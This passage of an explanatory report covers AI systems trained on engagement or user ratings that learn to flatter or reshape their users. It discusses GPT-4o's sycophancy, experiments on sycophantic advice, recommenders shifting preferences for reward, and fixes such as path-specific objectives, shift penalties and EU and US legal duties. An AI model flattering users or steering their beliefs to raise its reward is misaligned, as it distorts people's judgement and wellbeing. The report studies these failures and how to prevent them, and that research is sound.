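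The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to memory and newer data may have contributed. It did not report a test that removed only the new reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. However, the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic included the restored one, from March. The new reward cannot explain that, although OpenAI's first statement, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), suggests that its training already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in some form.

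OpenAI's choice of which version to release also favoured sycophancy. Engineers made many candidates and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, users preferred replies from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Choosing the version that brings people back is an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, and it can reward effects on users that training on single replies does not count.

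GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

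The *Times* also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people, but too small a share of users to affect average ratings much.

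### What sycophantic advice does to people

The most direct evidence that sycophantic advice affects judgement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans each described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved. These were the differences on seven-point scales after the conversation:

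| Measure | Sycophantic model, against disapproving model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

The other two experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined conflicts and found larger effects on judgement. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence. Replies with a warm, human style changed people's judgement no more than neutral ones did.

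The experiments measured whether people said they would return to the model, not whether they came to rely on it, so the word "dependence" in the title is stronger than the evidence. It is also hard to say how much of the difference between the groups comes from sycophancy, because disapproval may have made the other group less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they did not include a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval.

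Ibrahim and colleagues did compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that some of the effect they found may have come from the disapproving replies.

Their main experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day, or to no AI. The gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from the AI was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among those who had the sycophantic AI than among those who had the neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51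 against 5.70). They spent no less time with other people, and the sycophantic AI had no measurable effect on how well they felt others understood them. The differences in advice-seeking and satisfaction were small, but they appeared even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that an earlier four-week trial found no significant effects from the type of chatbot researchers assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this does not show that use caused loneliness, because lonely people may seek out chatbots more.

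### How models score and what users prefer

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, appears to mean percentage points. On general requests for advice, for example, humans affirmed the user in 39 per cent of cases and the models did so in about 87 per cent, a difference of 48 points.

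Companies have since replaced many of those models. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide scores for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller and more recent OpenAI model. They tested it with no special instructions and with instructions to be more objective or more sycophantic:

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
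| Prioritise accuracy | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The first column gives results for opinion questions and the second for factual ones. Sycophancy remains substantial in at least one recent model, but a written instruction can reduce it without retraining. The scores do not show whether training on user ratings caused the sycophancy, and results from one small model may not apply to other current assistants.

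Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with the model and another 198 use it for feedback on emails. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though it was the most accurate under pressure. But the sycophantic versions scored no higher than the model with no special instructions. The version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. With about 50 people per version in each study, modest differences could have gone undetected.

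In another test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, without labels. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to mention feeling understood and the ease of the conversation, whereas those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice. A reward based on users' choices would therefore favour sycophancy in personal conversations, but the complaints about GPT-4o suggest that people will tolerate only so much flattery.

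### Whether user feedback also corrects bad answers

Supporters of training on user feedback point out that users often know things that paid raters do not. A programmer knows whether the code ran, and a student knows whether she understood an explanation. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Meta's data, new users who gave more thumbs-downs were less likely to stay. Meta's version with a small weight on hearts also wrongly refused slightly fewer requests. Users' complaints alerted OpenAI to a problem that its formal tests had missed.

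*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all because developers do not understand all the ways it can go wrong. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that ratings are most useful when users can judge the result before they react. If an assistant writes code that fails, the user can give it a thumbs-down within minutes. If it falsely confirms a flight, she may give it a thumbs-up long before she reaches the airport and discovers the error. Advice not to apologize after a quarrel is even harder to judge, because she may never learn how the other person would have responded to an apology.

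Asking for ratings later would help in some of these cases, but fewer people would answer. Pettigrew's objection to judging nudges afterwards would also apply, because the advice may have changed the standard the user judges it by.

Negative ratings can also penalise good replies, since people may dislike a correct answer or a justified refusal. Before using thumbs-down ratings as a reward, a developer could ask experts to check a random sample of the replies that received them. Training on the ratings would probably improve the assistant if most of those replies contained mistakes, but it would make the assistant more sycophantic if many were accurate and users disliked them anyway.

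## Training methods that remove the incentive to influence

Developers can filter out harmful replies or demote one kind of post at a time, but the system may then learn another way to get the same reward, as the simulated booking assistant did. A more general remedy is to change the training so that influencing people no longer increases the reward. The papers that propose such methods report tests on simulated users or mathematical analyses, so their figures for lost engagement do not come from real people. Most of the evidence from real users concerns a different remedy, rewarding something better than engagement.

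### Shorter horizons

A short enough horizon removes the reward for changing a user now to gain clicks later, as in the example with items A and B. Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain that some influence takes more steps than a short horizon covers, so the system never learns it. Other influence is possible within the horizon but loses more reward at first than it gains before the horizon ends.

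With a long enough horizon, influencing people can be optimal even if it lowers reward at first. Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved this for a simplified case in which a person's preferences can change only once and never change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy will eventually change the person's preferences, provided the horizon is long enough.

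A short horizon can also encourage influence, because the system ignores any harm that comes later. A misleading headline may get a click today and make the user distrust the feed next week, but a one-step system counts only the click. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. This explanation fits the live-stream test on Kwai, in which the short-horizon version interrupted people more and lost viewing time.

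Accidental shifts remain too, as they did with the short-sighted recommender in the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

An outer loop that keeps the best-scoring learners can bring the incentive back, and Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with "context swapping". Several learners train in parallel in separate copies of the environment and switch copies at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the sacrifice gives the first learner little advantage in the outer loop. In the two unit tests, swapping cut the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, which still cooperated as much as 20 per cent of the time.

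Context swapping did not work in the toy news service. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) repeated that simulation and found a likely reason. Swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift in users' interests. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, which increased the drift because accurate recommendations show users the same topics more often.

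A company could try something similar by moving groups of users between candidate versions of a feed every day, so that no version gets credit for how it has changed people. But the comparison would also miss slow benefits, such as growing trust in a feed that avoids clickbait.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues keep the long horizon but change how the system scores its actions. They call a part of the situation, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers cannot easily say what it should be like and deliberate attempts to change it could easily do harm. Designers can handle everything else, such as the cost of video bandwidth, through the reward as usual.

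The system then scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate part:

**score of a = E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]**

Here U is the total reward, a is the action being evaluated, and ā is a default action. Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have developed after ā. In a causal influence diagram, computing the reward with Z_ā cuts the path from the posts through the user's opinion to her clicks, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on her opinion. The direct path from posts to clicks remains, so the system can still learn what she likes.

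Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot-like agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary RL agent pushes him. The new objective scores the short path as if he were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If a random action happens to push him in, the agent then uses the short path. It adapts to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, but has no incentive to cause them.

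The method requires designers to estimate how the delicate state would have developed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate the effects of a trusted default policy. Designers can also use a rule for how such states usually change, or assume that the state stays the same.

They tested all three options on the toy news service. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly build loyalty by giving good recommendations. The outer loop scored each recommender as if it had not changed anyone's interests. All three options slowed the drift in interests, but none stopped it. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these simulated users become more interested in whatever they see.

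The method therefore protects people only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also imagine a user who is most interested in posts that would radicalise her. A path-specific objective would still favour those posts, because they match the interests she already has.

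The method's effect also depends heavily on what designers treat as delicate. In the simulation, loyalty changed about as much with the method as without it. If a feed is rewarded for return visits, as Kuaishou's is, people may worry most about the habit of opening the app. The system could still strengthen that habit unless designers also treated it as delicate, but doing so would remove part of the reward they wanted.

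The score is also hard to measure, because it describes someone who saw one set of posts but whose opinions developed as if she had seen another, and no such person exists. Even carefully randomised experiments can identify such effects only over a single step, so designers have to use a simulator or make further assumptions about how people change.

### Penalties on induced shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) leave the incentive in place but make the system pay for acting on it. The penalty requires an estimate of tastes that nobody can observe, which they obtain as follows:

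1. A neural network reads a user's past feeds and choices and estimates how likely she is to have each possible set of tastes.
2. A fixed formula for how people choose turns this estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the recorded choices.
3. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a feed, draw a choice from the prediction, add both to the user's history and repeat.
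4. To estimate what would have happened under a different recommender from the start, another network works back from the user's later choices to her initial tastes. The simulation then runs forward from there.

Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with "safe shifts", which are changes that designers trust not to be especially harmful. They use two: no change at all, and the change that would occur under a random feed. The distance from a safe shift is

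**D = Σ [ r(u_t) − r(u_safe) ]**

where r is the value of the item the user chose, u_t is her tastes at the time, and u_safe is the tastes she would have had under the safe shift. D is large when the items suit the tastes she has acquired much better than the tastes she would otherwise have had. With the weights that Carroll and colleagues chose, subtracting both penalties is equivalent to adding together three scores: one by her current tastes, one by her initial tastes, and one by her tastes under a random feed.

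These are the results for long-horizon recommenders, all tested on the original simulated users:

| How the user's choices are scored | Trained on simulated users: no penalty | With penalty | Trained on the learned model: no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By her tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| By her tastes at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| By her tastes under a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |

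The penalty cut engagement by 30 per cent when the recommender trained directly on the simulated users and by 14 per cent when it trained on the learned model. In the first case, engagement fell below the 5.71 that the short-sighted recommender achieved without a penalty. But measured by users' initial tastes, the penalised recommender scored 6.21, while the short-sighted one scored only 1.99.

The improvement in the last two rows is unsurprising because the penalty put those scores into the reward. Those scores also improved when the recommender had learned only from a model of users, which is a more useful finding. However, that model was built from unusually helpful records. Half came from a recommender that picked themed feeds at random, and the rest from one that showed the random mix 80 per cent of the time. A commercial platform's records would come mostly from feeds designed to engage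 people, and would contain much less evidence about how tastes develop without such feeds.

Engineers reproducing the method should also check the sign of the penalty. The paper's printed algorithm adds the penalty D to the reward, which would encourage shifts, but the stated objective subtracts it. The results fit the stated objective.

A penalty also discourages harmless shifts that are missing from the list of safe ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues considered a stricter rule that allows only policies under which people's preferences develop exactly as they would without the system. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing.

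### Both methods applied to items A and B

In the earlier example, the probability of a click on A starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 each time B is shown. The table shows the score for ten showings under three objectives. The path-specific objective keeps A's probability at 0.4. The penalties subtract a number of clicks for each unit rise in A's probability, so a penalty of 6 subtracts 0.6 clicks for a rise of 0.1.

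| Policy | Actual clicks | Path-specific score | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B once, then A | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| B twice, then A | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| B three times, then A | 5.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Under the path-specific objective, every B lowers the score, so the feed shows only A. With a penalty of 3, the feed still shows B twice. The penalty must reach 6 before showing only A is at least as good as every alternative. In either case, the company loses 1.2 of the 5.2 clicks, or 23 per cent, by removing the influence.

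A longer series needs a larger penalty. With 100 showings instead of ten, the penalty would have to be 96, because each rise in A's probability would be rewarded many more times. Carroll and colleagues' distance D avoids this problem by growing with every later showing of A. But the weight still matters, because a feed that gave equal weight to actual clicks and to the path-specific score would show B twice, for an average of 4.2 rather than 4.0.

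Both methods would also stop a feed from using chess lessons to introduce people to chess matches, even if those people would have welcomed it.

### Keeping preferences where they started

Dean and Morgenstern reward a recommender for keeping a person's preferences stable. They model preferences as directions in space, and the reward is p_t·p_0, the similarity between the person's current and initial preferences. Always recommending the item closest to the initial preferences scores poorly, because the person's preferences gradually move all the way to that item.

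Their solution is to recommend a random mix of items whose pulls cancel out. For items q₁, q₂ and so on, shown with probabilities α₁, α₂ and so on, they calculate the matrix

**Σ = α₁q₁q₁ᵀ + α₂q₂q₂ᵀ + …**

Under certain conditions, her preferences settle near the dominant eigenvector of this matrix, the direction in which the mix pulls most strongly. The designer therefore chooses probabilities that align this eigenvector with her initial preferences.

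Suppose her preferences point at 0 degrees and the only items are at 30 degrees on either side. If the feed always shows one of them, her tastes move 30 degrees and her liking for it approaches the maximum of 1. If it shows each item half the time, the dominant direction is 0 degrees and her tastes stay roughly where they are. Her liking for each item then stays near 0.87, which in this example is about 13 per cent below the maximum.

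The method needs a suitable range of items. If the two items were 50 degrees to either side, liking one would eventually mean disliking the other, and the even mix would push her towards one and away from the other. The proof also assumes that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time. Otherwise, each new item keeps moving their preferences, though small steps may keep them close to the target.

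The designer must also know the person's initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that the designer can in principle infer these preferences from accurate ratings of sufficiently varied items, even though recommending those items changes the person's tastes. They leave the harder case of noisy ratings to future work.

### Rewarding something better than engagement

Designers can instead accept that a system will influence people and try to reward the right influence. For example, they can reward a system when users say in a survey that a post was worth reading, rather than when they click on it. Survey answers have faults too. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, ranking by users' stated preferences tended to drop tweets from the other political side.

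Survey answers are also scarce. If only 2 per cent of users replied, an experiment that requires 38,000 answers per group would need about 1.9 million users in each. A company could train a model to predict the missing answers, but a policy could then exploit the model's mistakes, as OneRec's policy did.

Asking people for feedback later gives them time to discover the consequences, but it can strengthen the incentive to influence them. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until he has seen them. If the system scores each showing by his opinion at the time, converting him earns more points only when the system counts at least three steps. If it scores by his final opinion, converting him earns more after a single step, 100 points to 10. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare scoring by final opinion to the standard way of training chat assistants,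 in which a rater judges a reply after reading it and may have been swayed by it.

Asking users to state their goals in advance avoids this problem but risks reward lock-in, in which the system holds people to the preferences they started with. Asking them again each month might not help, since they would probably give the same answer. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders also show users the preferences they have inferred, with examples from each user's history. A user marked as a fan of 1970s musicals could reply that this is wrong, and the system would treat those films as an anomaly.

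Rewards based on learning gains or health outcomes depend less on whether people have come to like the system. The online linear algebra course used such a reward with real learners, with no clear increase in dropout. Health outcomes are harder to use because they arrive late and have many causes. Rewarding outcomes also does not rule out unwelcome methods, such as frightening a pupil into studying.

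Neither Kuaishou's cut in content-farm videos nor the demotion of hostile posts on X had a clear effect on time spent, which suggests that platforms can give up some content without losing much. But both changes targeted particular kinds of content, so they don't show what a company would lose by removing the incentive to change its users.

### Estimating how people would otherwise have changed

Path-specific objectives and shift penalties both need an account of how people would have changed without the system's influence, and the stationary approach needs people's original preferences and a rule for how those preferences change. Ashton and Franklin object that such an account cannot show which changes people welcome, and this would be true even if the account were perfect. A path-specific objective would not deliberately help someone who wants to learn to enjoy exercise, and a shift penalty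 could work against her.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method removes the incentive even if the estimate of how people would have behaved anyway is inaccurate, as long as it does not depend on the system's action. Suppose engineers wrongly assume that A's click probability would have been 0.6 anyway. Showing only A then scores 6.0, and showing B three times followed by A seven times scores 4.5, so the feed still shows A. If they wrongly assume 0.05, the feed shows B every time and users' interest in A rises. That is a bad error, but it happens because the estimate of what users like is wrong, and the rise in interest does not increase the feed's score.

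Shift penalties are less robust, because the reward still includes actual engagement and a poor model of users can make a harmful policy look safe. Engineers can look for signs of a poor model, however. In simulation, Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong formula for how people choose also made predictions of their choices worse, so a platform can compare its predictions with real choices. It could also keep a small group of users on a random feed and check whether the model predicts how their choices change over time.

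These methods do not identify which changes people want, but designers can leave those changes out of the delicate state. A tutor could earn reward for teaching algebra while its designers treat the pupil's attachment to the app as delicate. A social media user could choose for herself, for example by asking the feed to help her learn to like opera while keeping her political views protected. She would need to make that choice outside the feed, and the system would have to earn no reward from her answer. Otherwise, it would have an incentive to influence what she asked for.

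## Testing, monitoring and legal duties

People who cannot change how a system learns can still check what it does. A hospital can ask for evidence before it uses a dosing program, a regulator can ask what a feed rewards, and a court can make a company pay for harm. These checks apply to any training method, but laws differ on whether they cover unintended influence.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for an RL system in healthcare as a ladder with six rungs. Success on a higher rung does not make up for a failure lower down. The examples in the table are for a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis.

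| Rung | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Formulation** | Does the RL problem match the medical decision? | Doctors check whether a recorded drug order means that the patient got the drug |
| **Identification** | Can past records support the comparison? | Researchers count how many similar patients received the recommended doses |
| **Estimation** | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | At least two kinds of off-policy evaluation, compared with simple rules and usual practice |
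| **Stress testing** | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Researchers repeat the analysis with other rewards, sicker patients or fewer staff |
| **Prospective study** | Does the program help in real use? | A silent run, in which doctors do not see the advice, then a controlled trial |
| **Lifecycle** | Does the benefit last? | The hospital tracks doses, deaths, overrides and changes in its data |

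The AI Clinician's published results do not reach the fifth rung. PEARL, the walking app, reached it with a randomised trial, but the trial measured steps rather than health outcomes.

Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" for each study. It would state the highest rung reached, list every part of the reward, and describe the policies that the developers rejected. Treatments that doctors consider unacceptable should be ruled out completely rather than penalized, because other rewards can outweigh a penalty. In the AI Clinician's reward, for example, survival and death are 200 points apart. A penalty of 100 points for a dangerous dose would not stop the program from recommending it if, in the records, the dose appeared to raise the chance of survival by more than 50 percentage points. This can happen by chance when few patients have received the dose.

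The ladder focuses more on whether a system helps people than on how it does so. A walking app that made its users anxious could pass the fifth rung if the trial counted only steps. The sixth rung offers some protection, because Zhao wants developers to monitor which actions a policy takes. They could then see a drift towards frightening messages even while step counts rose. Zhao gives no evidence that following the ladder prevents harm.

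### Reward Reports

In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, documents that developers update for as long as a system is in use. Each report records the feedback the system receives, the measures of success its developers considered, and their reasons for choosing its states, actions and rewards. It also states when they must revise it, for instance after they evaluate the system's performance. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the risks of RL come largely from how designers specify the task, so outsiders need to see those choices before they can judge the results.

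A public record of changes would have helped in the dispute over Facebook's emergency measures in 2020. A Reward Report for Kuaishou's OneRec could record when and why engineers cut the reward for videos from content farms.

A report would need to include the system's horizon and any outer loop, such as how the company chooses between versions, to reveal an incentive to influence users. A reader could then draw a causal influence diagram and see whether the system could score higher by changing users. The report still would not show whether the system had learned to do so. It would also depend on the developer's honesty, which is one reason Gilbert and colleagues want third parties to audit the reports and litigants to be able to challenge them in court.

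### A check for unwanted influence

Developers need to measure users to find out how a system affects them. Before launch, a developer could plan to keep a long-run comparison group, track outcomes that the system is not rewarded for, and analyze results separately for vulnerable people. The plan could also include a rule for when to withdraw the system.

The comparison group is a random sample of users whom the developer keeps off the learning system for a year or more. They might get a chronological feed, or messages about walking chosen at random. Comparing them with other users can reveal slow changes that a two-week A/B test would miss, but the comparison alone can't show whether the system learned to cause those changes. Like the field experiments on feeds, it also misses effects that spread through the whole network. Uneven dropout between the groups can distort the results.

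Keeping people off a system can also harm them. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10 per cent of users. TikTok withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member was a 16-year-old boy who took his own life in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The case does not prove that the changes would have saved him, but a comparison group should still keep every known protection and go without only the system under test. The group can also be much smaller than TikTok's. On a platform with 100 million users, 10 per cent is 10 million people, hundreds of times more than the 17,400 per group that the proposed experiment on feeds would need.

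Measuring outcomes that the system is not rewarded for can reveal harm that the reward does not capture. For a feed, these outcomes might include users' sleep or how far they exceed the time they meant to spend. For a tutor, they might include students' scores on a test taken months later without the software. These measures miss any harm that nobody thought to measure, and survey answers may reflect the system's influence. The measures also lose their independence if managers use them to choose between versions. An outside body could keep some of them secret from the developers.

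Separate results for vulnerable people matter because overall averages can hide harm to them. Suppose 10 per cent of users sleep badly, and a new feed raises this to 15 per cent among the most vulnerable 2 per cent of users without affecting anyone else. The overall rate rises only to 10.1 per cent. Researchers would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. If they looked only at vulnerable users, about 690 in each group would be enough.

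A company testing a system's effects on vulnerable users would have to know who they were before the test began. The simulated assistant that Williams and colleagues trained could identify susceptible users from what they wrote, but a company that knew only its users' ages might not find the same people. Testing many groups also produces false alarms.

The withdrawal rule commits the developer to act on the other three results. Without such a rule, a company that finds more engagement and slightly worse sleep can always delay a decision by asking for another month of data. Zhao similarly recommends a review, a return to an earlier version or a new trial when a system's performance or data changes materially. The rule has to allow for repeated checks, because ten equally spaced checks of accumulating data, each at the 5 per cent level, give about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false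 alarm. Withdrawal may also come too late to undo a system's effects on people. On X, users' political views did not move back when researchers switched the algorithm off.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is illegal if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
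2. Its objective or its effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it covers any technique. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

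The Act's ban on manipulation can cover influence that a system learned without anyone intending it. The word "purposefully" suggests that a person must have planned the manipulation, but the ban's reference to effect suggests otherwise. The Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, accept that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training, including from RL on human feedback, even if nobody wanted it to.

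The harm condition excludes much of this influence. A feed that gradually made people fonder of partisan videos would probably not cause any one of them significant harm, even if the system had learned to do this because it brought clicks. Under the preamble, harm can build up over time, which makes the condition easier to meet in cases such as worsening eating disorders. Someone still has to show that people would have decided differently without the system, and a long-run comparison group is one of the few ways to show this.

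### Duties of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, the companies that run them must assess the serious risks from the design or functioning of their services, including their algorithms. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, such as testing and adapting their recommender systems.

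These duties concern the effects of the service, so they cover influence that a system has learned even if nobody intended it. But the company writes the first assessment itself, and may not look for influence it doesn't want to find. Independent auditors must check the company's compliance every year.

Under Article 40, a national regulator can approve researchers who study systemic risks in the EU and require a platform to give them data. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. Records of past A/B tests could show whether versions with longer horizons changed users more. The article does not entitle researchers to run their own experiment, which they would need to do if the platform had never compared different horizons.

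Article 38 requires each of these platforms to offer at least one version of its recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. Without profiling, the recommender lacks the information it would need to learn what influences a particular person. The platform can still promote whatever engages people on average, and the rule protects only users who choose that version.

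### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the European Commission used the DSA to challenge the design of three of the largest social networks. All its findings on design are preliminary, and the companies can examine the evidence and reply. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but only after a final decision.

The first finding, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), investigators thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Kuaishou, by contrast, treats frequent opening as a sign of satisfaction and rewards its feed when people return often.

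TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

On 10 July the European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) calls for Meta to switch off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, provide effective screen breaks, and make its recommender less "engagement-oriented". The Commission considers Meta's existing time-management tools too easy to dismiss. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of these findings contestable and the findings themselves largely strategic and symbolic.

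The finding closest to the argument about RL came on 6 November. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the harm came from repetition. They analysed internal documents and about 20,000 videos, and said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

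That method suits the DSA, which requires evidence of a risk and of inadequate safeguards. It does not establish user tampering, because an ordinary feedback loop can also create such a "rabbit hole".

The European Commission's proposed remedies would change what TikTok's recommendation system learns from. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want, and possibly to stop using viewing time as a signal. According to the article, viewing time currently outweighs users' requests to see less of something. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control.

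Martin reports that a proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would go further by forbidding platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could weaken the rule, since a platform might comply by adding a survey score with a tiny weight, which would leave its feed almost unchanged.

### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts have applied negligence law to the same products. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known as KGM, who said she became addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

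The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube records the jury's findings that the company was negligent in the design or operation of its service and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming KGM. The jury also found that YouTube knew, or should reasonably have known, that the service was likely to be dangerous to minors. The suit also alleged that the companies had failed to warn of the risks, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

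The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of which was Meta's responsibility, and $3 million in punitive damages. The Daily Journal reports that jurors split 10–2 on negligence and found that both companies had acted with malice. In California, malice means conduct intended to injure someone, or despicable conduct in conscious disregard of others' safety.

Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal against the verdict in July, after the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in June, according to WTOP News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026). The result could affect thousands of similar lawsuits. Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. YouTube argued at the trial that it is not a social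 media platform.

The appeals may depend on the distinction between design and content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so KGM's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, Kuhl ruled that Section 230 does not cover design choices and that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content". Meta says this theory improperly bypasses Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech.

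A company can be liable in negligence for influence it did not intend, if it should have known about the danger. But the verdict does not settle whether a company is liable for what its recommender has learned to show. A learned policy acts by choosing which video to show, so a claim about it is closer to a claim about content than a claim about autoplay, which works the same way whatever the next video is.

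The standard may also discourage testing, because a company that runs a long comparison and finds harm has created evidence that it knew about the harm. The DSA reduces this problem because failing to assess a risk is itself a breach.

### Rules on feeds in New York and Australia

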